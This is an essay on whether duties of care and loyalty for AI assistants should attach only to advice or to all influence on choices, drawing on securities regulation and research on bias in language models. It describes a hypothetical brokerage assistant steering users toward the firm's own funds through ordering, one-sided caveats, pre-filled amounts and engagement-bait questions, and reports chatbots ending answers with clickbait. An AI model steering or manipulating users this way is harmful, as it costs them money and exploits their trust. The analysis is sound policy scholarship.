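# Should an AI assistant's duties attach to advice or to all influence on choices?

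## What counts as advice and what counts as influence

An AI assistant that helps someone shop, invest, plan a trip or look after their health can affect their choices by recommending something, as a financial adviser or doctor does. It can also affect their choices without recommending anything, through which options it lists, the order it lists them in, how it describes them and when it mentions them. The legal and regulatory rules for people who recommend are old and fairly strict, but the rules for people who only arrange the options are newer, patchier and more disputed. It is still an open question where the duties of an AI assistant, and of the companies behind it, should begin.

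### A question about $10,000

A user with $10,000 in savings opens a brokerage app and asks its AI assistant what they could do with the money. The brokerage firm earns more when the user trades. The assistant doesn't recommend anything, but it lists a handful of funds with the firm's own at the top. It notes that the rival funds may charge fees and don't guarantee returns, but leaves out both caveats for the firm's funds, where they also apply. When the user taps a fund, the order form opens with $10,000 already in the amount box. Two days later one of the funds jumps in price, and the app messages the user about it. The assistant ends every reply with a question, such as "Would you like to see how these did last year?", which keeps the conversation going.

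The example is invented, but the setting is real. In September 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced AI agents in its app that can research investments and place trades on a customer's instructions. Roberts reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (2026) that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would get access, with a choice of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Robinhood holds that hosting these agents is not financial advice, and that a suggestion from one is like an answer from the internet or a friend. Roberts found it unclear who would be liable if something went wrong.

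Advice, or a recommendation, is a communication that a reasonable recipient would take as endorsing a specific choice. "Put the $10,000 in our bond fund" is advice. So is "people in your position usually do well with the bond fund", which endorses the fund without telling the recipient to choose it. The list in the savings example, taken at face value, is not advice, although securities law has its own test for a recommendation and a regulator might disagree. Influence below advice is any feature of an interaction that changes what people choose without endorsing a choice. Much of it is choice architecture, the way options are selected, ordered, described and presented.

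The caveats are an example of framing, which means describing the same facts in words that make one option look better or worse. Every statement in the reply is accurate, but the slant comes from which funds carry the warnings.

The $10,000 in the order form is a default, the option or amount that takes effect if the person changes nothing. *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024), a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, gives an inappropriately high suggested investment amount as an example of deceptive design. Defaults can also protect people. According to Robinhood's announcement (2026), customers must approve each of the agent's trades unless they turn that setting off.

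Timing is the choice of when a message reaches a person, separate from what it says. In the trading experiment that Gathergood and colleagues ran, one notification read "Is it time to buy or sell? Company F had recent gains!" It named a company but endorsed neither buying nor selling, and it popped up while participants were busy with a different task. In the savings example, the news of the price rise is just as true a week later, but the user is less likely to act on it then.

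The closing question is an engagement feature, a design element meant to make people use a product more often or for longer. Securities regulators use the term "digital engagement practices" for behavioural techniques and design features that engage retail investors on digital platforms. Researchers have started to describe engagement features in conversations with AI assistants. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) uses the category "interaction padding" for needlessly long replies and excessive follow-up questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests assistants for cliffhangers, unresolved threads and other tactics that prolong a conversation "beyond what the user actually asked for".

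That last condition matters because many closing questions are helpful. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a forum post from March 2026, reports a small test that counted bait separately from ordinary offers of further help. GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra related work in 70.6% of its answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 6.3%, and neither produced any bait. A rule against ending on an offer would therefore heavily restrict some models for doing something that many users presumably like.

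A provider has a conflict of interest when it gains from a choice that may be worse for the user. Steering is influence that moves choices toward options that benefit the provider or its partners, and a provider can have a conflict of interest without steering anyone.

### The same list without the motive

In a variant of this case, the list remains but the motive is gone. The fund at the top belongs to an outside company with no ties to the broker, and it comes first because of patterns the model learned from its training text. Nobody at the broker or the AI developer chose the order, and the broker earns the same whichever fund the user picks.

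Suppose that in both versions the top fund charges 0.8% a year, an equivalent fund further down charges 0.1%, and the same share of users choose the top one. On $10,000, each of those users pays about $80 in the first year instead of $10. The user's loss is the same in both versions, so anyone who wants to treat the two differently has to rely on the conflict or the intent.

A conflict of interest can also shape an assistant's output without anyone intending it. A firm might tune its assistant to raise trading revenue, and the assistant might end up putting the firm's funds first. The firm would profit from that ordering even though no one asked for it.

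There is decent evidence that accidental orderings happen. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation*, Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models, all now old, for investment picks across thousands of scenarios with different budgets, terms and risk tolerances. They measured concentration with the Gini index, which is 0 when picks are spread evenly over products and approaches 1 when nearly all go to a few. The average for the amounts invested was 0.93. The models repeatedly picked Apple and Microsoft, and prompts meant to remove the preference failed. A high index does not prove a mistake, since it would also rise if some products deserved more mentions. The models were also giving outright recommendations, unlike the assistant in the savings example.

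Newer models show something similar for consumer goods. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on products from cordless drills to boat cruises. It calls the models "emergent choice architects" because they put together a short list on the spot, though no one has selected the brands on it. Well-known brands were often missing. A brand's prominence correlated more with search interest and online chatter than with conventional popularity, though the study does not present this correlation as causal. The same question could also return different brands in a different order, which makes it hard to say what the assistant "normally" shows.

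An outsider can find it very hard to tell the original from the variant. *AI Watchdog* (2026) lists both routes to manipulative patterns in conversation. A company may optimise for engagement or sales, or the patterns may emerge from training, prompting and personalisation without anyone intending them. The engagement-bait post illustrates the difficulty. In March 2026 users complained that ChatGPT had started ending its answers with clickbait, and some blamed reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for preferred outputs. The post reports running a question known to bring out the behaviour ("How can I rake my yard?") 450 times without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of the conversation. None of the answers contained bait. On the ChatGPT website, the behaviour also seemed to start in several models at once and stop in all of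 them at once, which suggests that the system prompt had changed, though the post calls this timing evidence speculative. Even if a changed system prompt was the cause, it is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI wanted the bait or whether it was a side effect of another instruction.

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that AI programs lack intentions in the human sense, and that a law that depends on intention could end up immunising their use. They propose that courts either presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, or hold the people who build and run it to an objective standard such as reasonable care. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, prefer a list of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. On either approach, a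 lack of intent would not by itself settle the variant.

### Care, loyalty and what sets them off

A duty of care requires acting with reasonable competence and avoiding foreseeable harm. A duty of loyalty requires putting the user's interests ahead of one's own within a relationship. An adviser can meet either duty while breaching the other. In the savings example, the firm would need to ask whether a form filled in with someone's entire savings will leave some users short of rent money, as a matter of care, and why its own funds come first, as a matter of loyalty. The ordering in the variant involves no disloyalty, but the firm may have been careless if it never checked the order the model produced.

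Investment advisers in the United States owe their clients duties of care and loyalty, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains in its *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019). The duty of care requires advisers to give advice in the client's best interest, based on the client's objectives. The duty of loyalty requires them to eliminate, or fully and fairly disclose, every conflict of interest that might incline them "consciously or unconsciously" to give advice that is not disinterested. Because the duty covers unconscious influence, an adviser cannot defend an undisclosed conflict by pleading good faith.

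Duties differ in their trigger, the fact that must be present before they apply. According to the SEC's document, a broker owes a retail customer a special standard of conduct when it makes a recommendation, while an investment adviser's duty covers the entire relationship with the client. The same ordering of funds could therefore fall outside a broker's duty but inside an adviser's, even though its effect on the person reading the list is identical. The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, applies even without a recommendation. Gathergood and colleagues summarise it as requiring firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support retail customers in pursuing their financial objectives.

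### Who can owe a duty

Most assistants involve two kinds of company, a developer that trains the underlying model and a deployer that offers it to users. In Robinhood's case, OpenAI and Anthropic are developers and Robinhood is the deployer. The software itself is poorly suited to bear a legal duty. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that no one could enforce the duty against an AI agent, because it has no legal personhood, and that it has no assets to pay a judgment.

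Ayres and Balkin propose setting each company's duty by its role in producing the system. Even a company that only hosts a program for others to use would have to make the program reasonably safe if a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm. If courts adopted this proposal, Robinhood could owe its customers some duty even if it is right that hosting an agent is not advice.

More than one company may be responsible for the features of the savings example. Ordinary app code fills in the order form and sends the price message, so the deployer is responsible for those. The model generates the order of the funds, the lopsided caveats and the closing question. These may come from the developer's training, the deployer's system prompt or both, and the user cannot tell which.

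Developers also write standards of conduct that describe how their models should behave, and they train and test the models against them. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes it as partly a target and says that current models do not fully meet it. The Spec includes a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. If training produces behaviour that departs from the Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug. A user who lost money because of the bug could not sue the model, but a regulator with powers over deceptive practices may act against a company that breaks its public promises.

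A standard like this also covers less than a duty on a company would. OpenAI notes that the Model Spec describes the model, not the entire product, so a model could follow it fully inside an app that pre-fills an amount of $10,000 and sends a message whenever the price jumps.

Legal duties and standards of conduct can inform each other. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose designing AI agents to obey human laws. The content of a legal rule would then become a design target for the model, though the companies would still be legally responsible.

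### Four possible triggers

An assistant can change what a person chooses without endorsing any option. When it does, what else, if anything, must be true before its developer or deployer owes that person care or loyalty, and before the model's own standard of conduct should apply?

One way to dodge the question is to stretch the word "advice". In 2021 the SEC asked the public about software that optimises for revenue or engagement and significantly changes investors' behaviour. As the law firm Davis Polk relates, it wanted to know how such an effect bears on whether a digital engagement practice is making a recommendation. A yes would bring much of the savings example under existing rules. It would also make "advice" cover messages that no reader would take as an endorsement, and it would hide the real disagreement, which is about these four candidates:

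- Advice. Duties begin when the assistant endorses a specific choice. On a plain reading, both the savings example and its variant fall outside.
- Any influence. Duties begin when a feature of the interaction changes what people choose, compared with some other presentation that serves as the baseline. People who favour this trigger tend to start from the claim that no presentation is neutral. Both versions fall inside.
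- Trust, delegation or conflict. Duties begin when the user relies on the assistant or hands it a task, or when the provider gains from a choice that may be worse for the user. The original contains a conflict and the variant does not, so the variant turns on how far the user trusts the assistant or has left the decision to it.
- Manipulative method or listed feature. Duties begin when the provider uses a technique that counts as manipulation, on one of several competing definitions, or a feature that a regulator has put on a list. The filled-in $10,000 is an obvious candidate for such a list, and the accidental ordering is a much less obvious one.

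A trigger determines when a duty starts but not how much it requires. A rule could require full loyalty when an assistant gives advice and only ordinary care when its influence falls short of advice. It could also apply one trigger to the deployer and another to the model's standard of conduct.

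## The case for limiting duties to advice

Of the four triggers, advice has by far the most law behind it. Securities regulators have spent decades working out when a broker has recommended something. People who want duties to begin only with advice can accept that ordering, wording and timing change what people buy, but they hold that endorsing a choice differs from these influences in ways that justify a duty.

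### What is special about advice

One argument is that people rely more on advice than on other information. Someone whose broker says "buy the bond fund" may reasonably stop comparing funds, because the broker has taken over part of the decision, while someone given a list of funds still has to compare them. IIROC, then Canada's brokerage regulator, used this reasoning in its *Guidance on order execution only account services and activities* (2021). It said tailored information is more likely than general information to be a recommendation because clients are more likely to rely on it as relevant to them.

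This argument shows why advice should create a duty, but not that nothing else should. People may also rely on the order in which a firm lists funds, if they assume that it put the best one first. US courts already base duties on things other than advice in some cases. According to the SEC's *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), the release that adopted the current standard for brokers, courts applying state law have generally found a fiduciary duty where a broker controls a customer's assets or has a relationship of trust and confidence with the customer.

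Another argument is that firms need to know in advance when a duty applies. A broker can train its staff, and filter its assistant's output, to catch phrases like "you should buy". But it would have to show a list in several orders and compare the results to learn whether the order changes choices. The SEC gave a similar reason for making a "recommendation" the trigger for its obligation. It said the term's existing meaning would make clear when the obligation applied, and brokers had already built compliance systems around it. When the SEC proposed in 2023 to cover conflicts of interest in technology that guides investors even without a recommendation, industry groups objected that the definition had no discernible limits and might include Excel spreadsheets. SIFMA's *Digital Engagement Practices and Legal Challenges* (2024), a seminar outline from the US securities industry's trade association,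 lists these objections.

The industry also warns that a wider duty would discourage firms from providing useful information. SIFMA (2021) said that digital engagement practices, "used responsibly", had lowered costs, broadened the range of products and improved customer service. It told the SEC that further regulation could cut off less affluent and less financially educated investors, the people it would be meant to protect, from information and educational tools. Those investors might then turn to worse sources. The Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), which succeeded IIROC, says on its *Order Execution Only Project* page that self-directed investors increasingly turn to online forums, social media and financial influencers.

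The argument from autonomy is that adults who choose to make their own decisions should be able to. *Comments received in response to request for comments on Proposed new guidance* sets out the responses to CIRO's 2025 consultation on its rules for self-directed accounts. The Canadian Forum for Financial Markets argued that a trading platform cannot determine whether clients have "enough" information or make well-informed decisions. The broker TD Waterhouse, defending platforms that sell mainly their own products, said investors knowingly choose them. The Osgoode Investor Protection Clinic disagreed. It had seen inexperienced people suffer large losses on such platforms, and thought the rules assumed a financial literacy that many of them lack. CIRO partly agreed, and added a line to tell dealers not to assume that all clients start from the same level.

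I find the autonomy argument convincing for influences that people can see.

 It is weaker for the rest, since nobody can discount a slant they haven't noticed.

### How US regulators identify a recommendation

Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker recommends a securities transaction or an investment strategy, including a type of account, to a retail customer. A broker owes no duty under it for orders that customers place unprompted, and no general duty to monitor their accounts. A broker that makes a recommendation must disclose the material facts and its conflicts, take care that the recommendation is in the customer's best interest, address the conflicts, and maintain policies for complying with the rule. It may still recommend its own funds and profit from them, but it cannot place its interest ahead of the customer's. The customer cannot waive these protections, as staff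 explain in the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions on Regulation Best Interest* (2020).

The SEC declined to define "recommendation" in the rule because it thought any definition would cover too much, too little or both. It looks at whether a communication "reasonably could be viewed as a 'call to action'" and whether it reasonably would influence an investor to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a firm tailors a message to a customer or a targeted group, the more likely the message is to count as a recommendation.

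These factors go back to NASD Regulation's *Notice to Members 01-23* (2001), which dealt with websites and email. NASD Regulation was a forerunner of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. The test is objective, so it depends on a message's content, context and presentation rather than the firm's intentions. No single factor is decisive. A message that people would reasonably view as a recommendation still counts as one if it carries a disclaimer. Firms should also carefully review unrequested information about a particular security, whether an employee or a computer program decided to send it.

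NASD Regulation's examples are more useful than the factors. A search tool generally falls outside the definition if customers choose the criteria and the results don't favour securities that the firm trades in or promotes. News alerts that customers sign up for also generally fall outside it. A tool generally falls inside the definition if it takes a customer's goal, age, finances and risk tolerance and displays specific securities the customer could buy to meet the goal, even if it doesn't tell the customer to buy any of them. Mining a customer's online activity to send specific investment suggestions also counts.

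The US test therefore covers more than an explicit "buy this", and likely influence is one of its factors. This breadth makes the test harder to evade, but it also weakens the argument about notice, because firms get a set of factors and examples instead of a rule.

If a broker has agreed to monitor an account, the SEC treats even silence after each agreed review as an implicit recommendation to hold. The agreement can be oral or implied by the broker's conduct. An assistant that tells a customer "I'll keep an eye on your portfolio" might therefore commit its firm to a recommendation every time it checks and finds nothing to report. This fits the reliance argument well, since the customer takes silence to mean that all is well only because the broker promised to look.

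### Advice to one person and advice to everyone

US law also separates personal from impersonal advice, partly to protect free speech. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court considered whether Christopher Lowe, who had a criminal record, and his companies could be permanently barred from publishing newsletters with investment advice and commentary because they were not registered as investment advisers. The Court held that the newsletters fell within the Investment Advisers Act's exclusion for bona fide publications, so their publishers were not "investment advisers" under the Act. In the Court's reading, Congress mainly wanted to regulate the business of giving personalised advice and was wary of licensing the press.

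The majority decided the case on the statute, but Justice White's concurrence reached the constitutional question. He argued that the government may license professionals who exercise judgment on behalf of a particular client whose circumstances they know, but that licensing becomes a restriction on speech where that personal connection is missing.

*Lowe* gives the advice-only position a principled reason to treat a personal adviser differently from a publisher. But the distinction depends on whether the advice is personal, not on whether it endorses a specific choice. A newsletter that urges every subscriber to buy a stock still falls outside the Act, as long as it stays impersonal. The case also concerned who needs a licence to publish and did not decide how a licensed broker may design its own customers' screens, so it helps a firm less in defending a pre-filled order form than in defending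 a market report.

UK rules also give weight to whether advice is personal. A firm makes a personal recommendation when it presents a particular investment as suitable for someone or bases the recommendation on that person's circumstances. A recommendation addressed only to the public does not count. When a firm makes a personal recommendation, it must assess whether the investment suits that person.

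In 2026 the UK added a lighter category called targeted support. According to the FCA's *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025), the regulator's board made the final rules on 26 February 2026, with a start date of 6 April. The FCA explains that firms with permission to offer targeted support can make suggestions designed for groups of consumers with common characteristics. For example, a bank might suggest an option to customers who hold a lot of cash and have no debts, without examining each customer's finances. Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025) reports that firms won't have to establish that the support is suitable for the individual, but will need reasonable grounds to think that it leaves the client better off than no support would.

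The law firm Freshfields' *FCA finalises targeted support rules* (2026) describes the targeted support regime as filling a gap between generic guidance and individualised advice. This suggests a compromise for people who worry that duties would discourage sharing information. Duties could still apply only to endorsements, but become stricter the more personal the endorsement is.

### Canada drops its influence test

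Canada has tried both an influence test and an endorsement test on the same firms. Its "order execution only" dealers run accounts for people who make their own investment decisions. These dealers don't have to check whether an investment suits the client, but in return they may not recommend anything. The meaning of "recommendation" therefore determines what they can show clients on screen.

IIROC's 2021 guidance defined a recommendation as any communication, whether produced by a person or a computer, that could "reasonably be expected to influence" an investor's decision about a security. The definition extended well into choice architecture, the way options are presented. IIROC objected to dealers requiring more clicks to trade a rival's product, or presenting information about it less prominently, partly because such practices could influence clients' decisions.

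Dealers disliked the test. In CIRO's *Comments received in response to request for comments on Non-tailored Advice*, the broker Questrade complained that the broad language restricted proactive, factual market updates. CIRO (2026) announced a replacement on 12 March 2026. In *New guidance on order execution only account services and activities*, CIRO says firms had feared that even objective statements would count if they happened to influence a client, and acknowledges comments about a "chilling effect".

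This is the best evidence for the claim that a duty based on influence suppresses useful information. But it is mostly testimony from dealers with a commercial interest in looser rules, and CIRO cites no count of the messages they held back. However, the Osgoode clinic also supported the clearer and narrower interpretation, despite its worries about inexperienced investors.

The replacement, CIRO's *Guidance on order execution only account services and activities* (GN-3200-26-001), took effect immediately. A communication is now a recommendation if it endorses a specific investment decision for the client, or if a reasonable client might perceive it as an endorsement, even if the dealer intended none. CIRO's Investor Advisory Panel pointed to research showing that general information can drive investors' behaviour. CIRO agreed, but answered that such influence is permissible unless a reasonable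 client would see the information as an endorsement.

The test concerns whether the dealer endorsed the purchase, so a dealer can't escape it by saying that a message isn't tailored to anyone. In CIRO's example, a dealer tells every client that now is the right time to buy a particular security, and each client could reasonably take this as a recommendation to them. A dealer may, however, pass on a third party's research report with a "buy" rating if the dealer makes explicitly clear that the rating is the third party's and that the dealer does not endorse it. That kind of disclaimer can work because the client then understands that the opinion isn't the dealer's.

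Dealers may send factual alerts about market news, dividends, price movements and portfolio performance, including alerts that the client never requested. They may warn clients about borrowing to invest or about crypto assets. They may use a client's own data to flag excessive trading or idle cash. They can also offer several kinds of tools:

- Filters that search the dealer's full range of products by objective criteria, such as cost or risk rating, which the client selects.
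- Sample portfolios that show a mix of asset types for, say, a conservative investor, but name no specific securities.
- Rebalancing tools that return a portfolio to an allocation the client has chosen.

The difficult cases arise when a tool returns a single product. CIRO warns that clients may reasonably see this as an endorsement, even if they supplied all the inputs themselves. A single result may be acceptable if it comes from a client's own narrow filter. CIRO's concern is that dealers will use pre-set filters or a short product list to limit the options until the client has no meaningful choice. It also wants clients to be able to opt out of any tool, and opposes default sequences that steer them toward a specific decision.

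A single factual alert about a fund is not a recommendation, but repeated alerts about the same product could also, depending on the context, suggest that the dealer endorses it. CIRO doesn't say how many alerts would do so. Promotional language about a named product makes a message more likely to be an endorsement, and sending the message unprompted can too, if its content already leans towards endorsement. Several dealers asked CIRO to define "specific investment decision", and it refused, partly because the sub-definitions in the 2021 guidance had caused confusion.

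### Duties that need no recommendation

CIRO's rules on conflicts of interest apply whether or not a dealer recommends anything. Dealers must identify material conflicts and either address them in the client's best interests or avoid them, and disclosure alone is not enough. CIRO's examples include filters that prioritise securities on which the dealer earns more, and nudges toward the dealer's own products. Promoting those products over similar ones from other companies would "almost always" fail the requirements.

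Some engagement features fall under the same rules. CIRO mentions social feeds that award points or otherwise encourage behaviour at odds with general investment principles. Tools designed to increase trading without a clear benefit to the client may create a material conflict, and dealers should generally avoid them. Dealers should also assess the design and risks of their tools, keep the criteria objective and reproducible, and monitor client outcomes.

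Even Canada's regulator, which deliberately moved from a test of influence to one of endorsement, did not adopt a purely advice-based regime. It could narrow the definition of a recommendation at less risk to clients because the conflict rules still covered much of what the old definition had caught. If a dealer made clients click more times to buy a rival's fund, for instance, that would now raise a question about the dealer's conflict of interest, whether or not it counted as a recommendation. Canada's experience is decent evidence against calling all influence "advice", but it provides no evidence about what would happen if a regulator removed every duty covering influence short of advice.

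### When a chatbot's answer becomes advice

Regulation Best Interest and CIRO's guidance bind registered firms, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot is usually not a broker. The question in *Lowe* is more relevant to that developer, namely whether it is in the business of giving personalised investment advice. Lowe's subscribers all received the same newsletter, whereas a chatbot generates its answer for one person, often after that person has described their income, debts and plans. A developer might respond that the chatbot is more like a reference book that people consult for themselves. *Lowe* doesn't settle this, but the chatbot resembles a newsletter less as it stores more information about a user.

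If we set aside who needs a licence, we can apply the tests for a recommendation to each step of a conversation. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what a bond fund is. The answer is education. The user then asks how a cautious saver might divide $10,000, and the chatbot describes a typical mix of asset types, similar to one of CIRO's sample portfolios. Next, the user asks for bond funds that charge less than 0.2% a year. If the chatbot lists all of them and explains the order, its answer resembles the output of a permitted filter. Finally, the user asks "So which one?" and the chatbot names a fund, which is advice under any of the tests. The user reached that advice through ordinary follow-up questions.

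A chatbot's answer can also become advice before it endorses a particular choice. A chatbot that asks about a user's age, finances and risk tolerance, then lists specific funds that would meet the user's goal, has done something NASD Regulation included in its 2001 definition. CIRO likewise judges the combined output of several tools as well as each tool separately. Applying this approach to a chatbot would mean assessing the whole conversation, since there might be no endorsement in any single reply.

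A disclaimer helps when it changes what a reasonable person would understand, for example by explaining that a list covers only one firm's products or that a portfolio is typical of cautious investors in general. Adding "This is not financial advice" after "I'd buy the bond fund" changes very little. CIRO wants explanations like the first two next to the tool and repeated where necessary, because clients may not absorb a warning they saw once when they opened the account. A standard line beneath every reply, whatever the topic, presumably does less.

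The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA 2021), whose members include the securities regulators of the 50 US states, would have let firms use chatbots for simple facts, such as stock prices and account values, but not to formulate or communicate recommendations. Robinhood's trading agents already go well beyond those limits. CIRO, by contrast, kept its 2026 guidance technology-neutral, so a chatbot in a Canadian dealer's app faces the same endorsement test as an email. When commenters asked CIRO to make dealers tell investors how they use AI, it replied that the issue extended beyond self-directed accounts and referred firms to a separate notice on AI from Canada's securities regulators.

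Chatbots also make the notice argument harder to defend. A firm can read an email before sending it, but a language model may answer the same question with a neutral list one time and a clear favourite the next. By testing and filtering replies, the firm can estimate how often its assistant gives advice, but it can't know in advance which conversations will trigger the duty.

### Designing around the trigger

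The obvious objection to an advice-only rule is that firms can avoid the duty and still make the sale. A broker that used to recommend its own fund can instead list it first and message customers when its price rises.

NASAA replied to this in 2021 by reading "recommendation" broadly. It argued that existing principles already covered most digital engagement practices, and that prompts and "nudges" that encourage trading in apps are recommendations, even if only to trade. It also counted curated lists and investment ideas shown at order placement as recommendations. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, likewise argued that digital engagement practices are persuasive calls to action. Lee (2021), then an SEC commissioner, argued only that a test based on principles can evolve with the technology.

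NASAA went further, suggesting that the SEC could treat practices as recommendations if they are "reasonably designed" to affect investor behaviour or simply have that effect. Duties would then attach to influence, even if the rule called it a recommendation. Firms would again have to measure effects to know whether their duties applied, and a factual alert that moved customers to trade could count as advice. This is close to the test that Canada introduced in 2021 and abandoned in 2026. NASAA later supported the SEC's 2023 proposal and said that new regulation was needed to address conflicts in these technologies, which suggests that it no longer thought a broad reading of "recommendation" would be enough.

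A more moderate reading keeps endorsement as the trigger but includes implied endorsements. It would cover a firm that replaces "buy our fund" with a "top picks" list or five alerts in a week, because reasonable customers would understand these as recommendations. But customers would not see an endorsement in an ordering they take for alphabetical or a default they click past, so the duty would not apply to influence of that kind. A test that depends on what customers perceive will therefore tend to miss the best-hidden influences, which gives a firm that wants to avoid the duty a reason to use them.

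### The savings example under an advice-only rule

The brokerage assistant does not appear to endorse any of the funds it lists, so a duty limited to advice would not apply. A US regulator might still treat the list as a recommendation, because it includes specific securities in response to a personal question and favours the firm's own products. The case for treating it as a recommendation would be considerably stronger if the assistant had also asked about the user's goals and risk tolerance.

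Warnings that appear only beside the rival funds probably don't amount to an endorsement either, although a reasonable user might infer one. Supporters of an advice-only rule can point out that other laws deal with slanted statements. SIFMA made this argument about US brokers, whose communications with retail investors already fall under separate FINRA rules.

The $10,000 in the order form could look like a suggested amount, or like a convenience that saves the user from retyping a figure they had already given. CIRO has said that dealers may pre-populate tools with a client's data solely to make them easier to use, provided they explain that the output depends on that data. But CIRO was discussing decision-making tools, and pre-filling an amount is riskier in an order form that commits someone's entire savings.

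The message about the price rise is factual, and one such message would not count as a recommendation under CIRO's test, though a series of them about the same fund might. The assistant's closing question does not endorse any investment.

A strict advice-only rule would therefore not cover most of the example, though it would most likely cover the list. CIRO's conflict rules would cover more, including the position of the firm's own funds and the missing caveats. They would not apply to the variant, where an unconnected company's fund comes first by accident, because there is no conflict. The broker might still fall short of CIRO's expectation that it check its tools and use objective, reproducible criteria, but that expectation concerns care rather than advice.

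If the user then asks "Which would you pick?" and the assistant names the fund at the top, the reply is a recommendation in both versions. Under Regulation Best Interest, the broker would have to justify that recommendation as in the user's best interest when an equivalent fund charges far less. A user who picks the same fund from the list without asking pays the same fee, but under a strict advice-only rule the broker would not have to justify anything.

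## The case for covering every influence on a choice

People who want duties to cover every influence argue that the harm is the same whether an adviser recommended an expensive fund or an app listed it first. If the law regulates advice because advice changes what people buy, they say, it should also regulate anything else that does.

### No neutral way to present options

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known version of this argument in *Nudge* (2008). They imagine the head of a school food service who discovers that the placement of food in the cafeteria changes what children eat. She has to put the food somewhere. She could arrange it to make the children better off, to match what they would have picked anyway, to maximise profits or to favour the suppliers offering the largest bribes. She could also arrange it at random. Every arrangement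 affects what the children eat, so Thaler and Sunstein conclude that no design is neutral.

An AI assistant has less room for neutrality than a cafeteria arranging its food. A website can show 500 funds and let the user sort them, but an assistant answering in a paragraph has to leave out nearly all of them and mention one first. A random order would give every fund an equal chance of being first, but each user would still see some fund first, and it would be an expensive one as often as a cheap one. Sorting by fee is probably better for most savers, but it still influences their choices, and it may influence as many people as sorting by the firm's profit would.

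The argument rules out the common defence that a firm "only showed the options" and therefore had no effect on the choice. A firm also could not comply with a duty by refraining from influence, so any sensible duty has to concern how it influences people.

But the fact that influence is unavoidable doesn't show that every influence needs a duty. Friends and shopkeepers can't avoid influencing people either, and hardly anyone wants a legal duty attached to their every remark. If every presentation influences choices, a regulator needs another test to decide which presentations to worry about, such as whether the influence harms the user or serves the firm at the user's expense.

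Thaler and Sunstein also defended a more modest claim, that governments and employers may arrange choices to leave people better off by their own standards, as long as people can easily choose otherwise. Their claim implies a duty for every broker or AI company only if we add a premise about what businesses owe their customers.

### Influence moves into design

Firms can easily design around a rule that covers only advice, which is also an argument for a wider rule. The narrow rule gives them a reason to move their influence from what staff say to what appears on screen.

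In August 2021 the SEC asked the public about digital engagement practices and heard both sides of this question. It received more than 2,300 comments, many from ordinary investors who filled in a short "feedback flyer". The SEC's 2023 proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, summarises the replies. Robinhood pointed out that Regulation Best Interest, the US standard for brokers' recommendations, does not apply to its self-directed model. The Pace Investor Rights Clinic had surveyed investors, many of whom said that features such as push notifications and lists of the day's biggest movers influenced their decisions. The clinic added that such features may also influence people who aren't conscious of it. One commenter, a professional game designer, had started as a value investor and drifted into day trading after using trading apps, and said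 that friends who traded on the apps talked "more like gamblers than actual investors".

These comments make it plausible that an advice-only rule leaves a gap, but they are weaker evidence that firms moved into design *because* of the rule. A law review article that the SEC cites attributes the rise of investing apps largely to commission-free trading and fractional shares, which would have drawn customers regardless of the rules on advice. Even if firms do exploit the gap, regulators could close much of it with a rule about conflicts of interest or a list of banned features, without covering every influence.

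### Testing on millions of people

A human broker talks to customers one at a time and rarely learns which phrase made the sale. With A/B testing, an app can show one version of a screen to half its users and another to the rest, count the trades and keep the version that earns more. The SEC reported that its staff had seen firms use technology to analyse how well particular features influence retail investors. It also described software that can send customers more notifications about a product depending on where they pause while scrolling.

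Small effects add up across millions of customers. Suppose a broker with 29 million customers, about as many as Robinhood has, changes the order in which it lists funds, and this moves one customer in 200 from a fund that charges 0.1% a year to an equivalent that charges 0.8%. If each of them invests $10,000, these 145,000 people together pay about $10 million more in the first year. None of them would have reason to suspect the ordering, and if screens were personalised, they couldn't discover it by comparing theirs with a friend's.

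Mistakes spread just as fast. In one of the SEC's examples, an algorithm gradually comes to favour investments that are more profitable for the firm, and the firm's chatbot, notifications and automated adviser pass this bias on to many customers at once.

This argument also weakens the claim by supporters of an advice-only rule that firms can't know in advance whether an ordering changes choices. A firm that runs A/B tests to raise its trading revenue has already measured the effect. But this reply works only against firms that test. A small broker that lists its funds in the order someone typed them in may not know whether the order affects what customers choose.

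Scale also multiplies good influences and bad advice, so it isn't a reason to attach duties to all influence rather than to advice. It is a better reason to expect more of large systems, for example that their owners test them for harm and keep records, than to impose a duty on every firm for every influence it has.

### What the SEC proposed in 2023

The SEC made the fullest attempt to turn these arguments into law. In July 2023 it voted three to two to propose rules for brokers and investment advisers, which would have applied whenever a firm used a "covered technology" in an "investor interaction".

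The SEC's proposal defined a covered technology as a function, algorithm, model or similar process that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". Despite the proposal's title, this definition went well beyond predictive analytics and AI. It included both simple and advanced tools, whether the firm built or licensed them. The relevant behaviour included trading more often and referring friends, as well as buying and selling. The SEC said the definition would reach design elements that nudge, prompt or cue investors.

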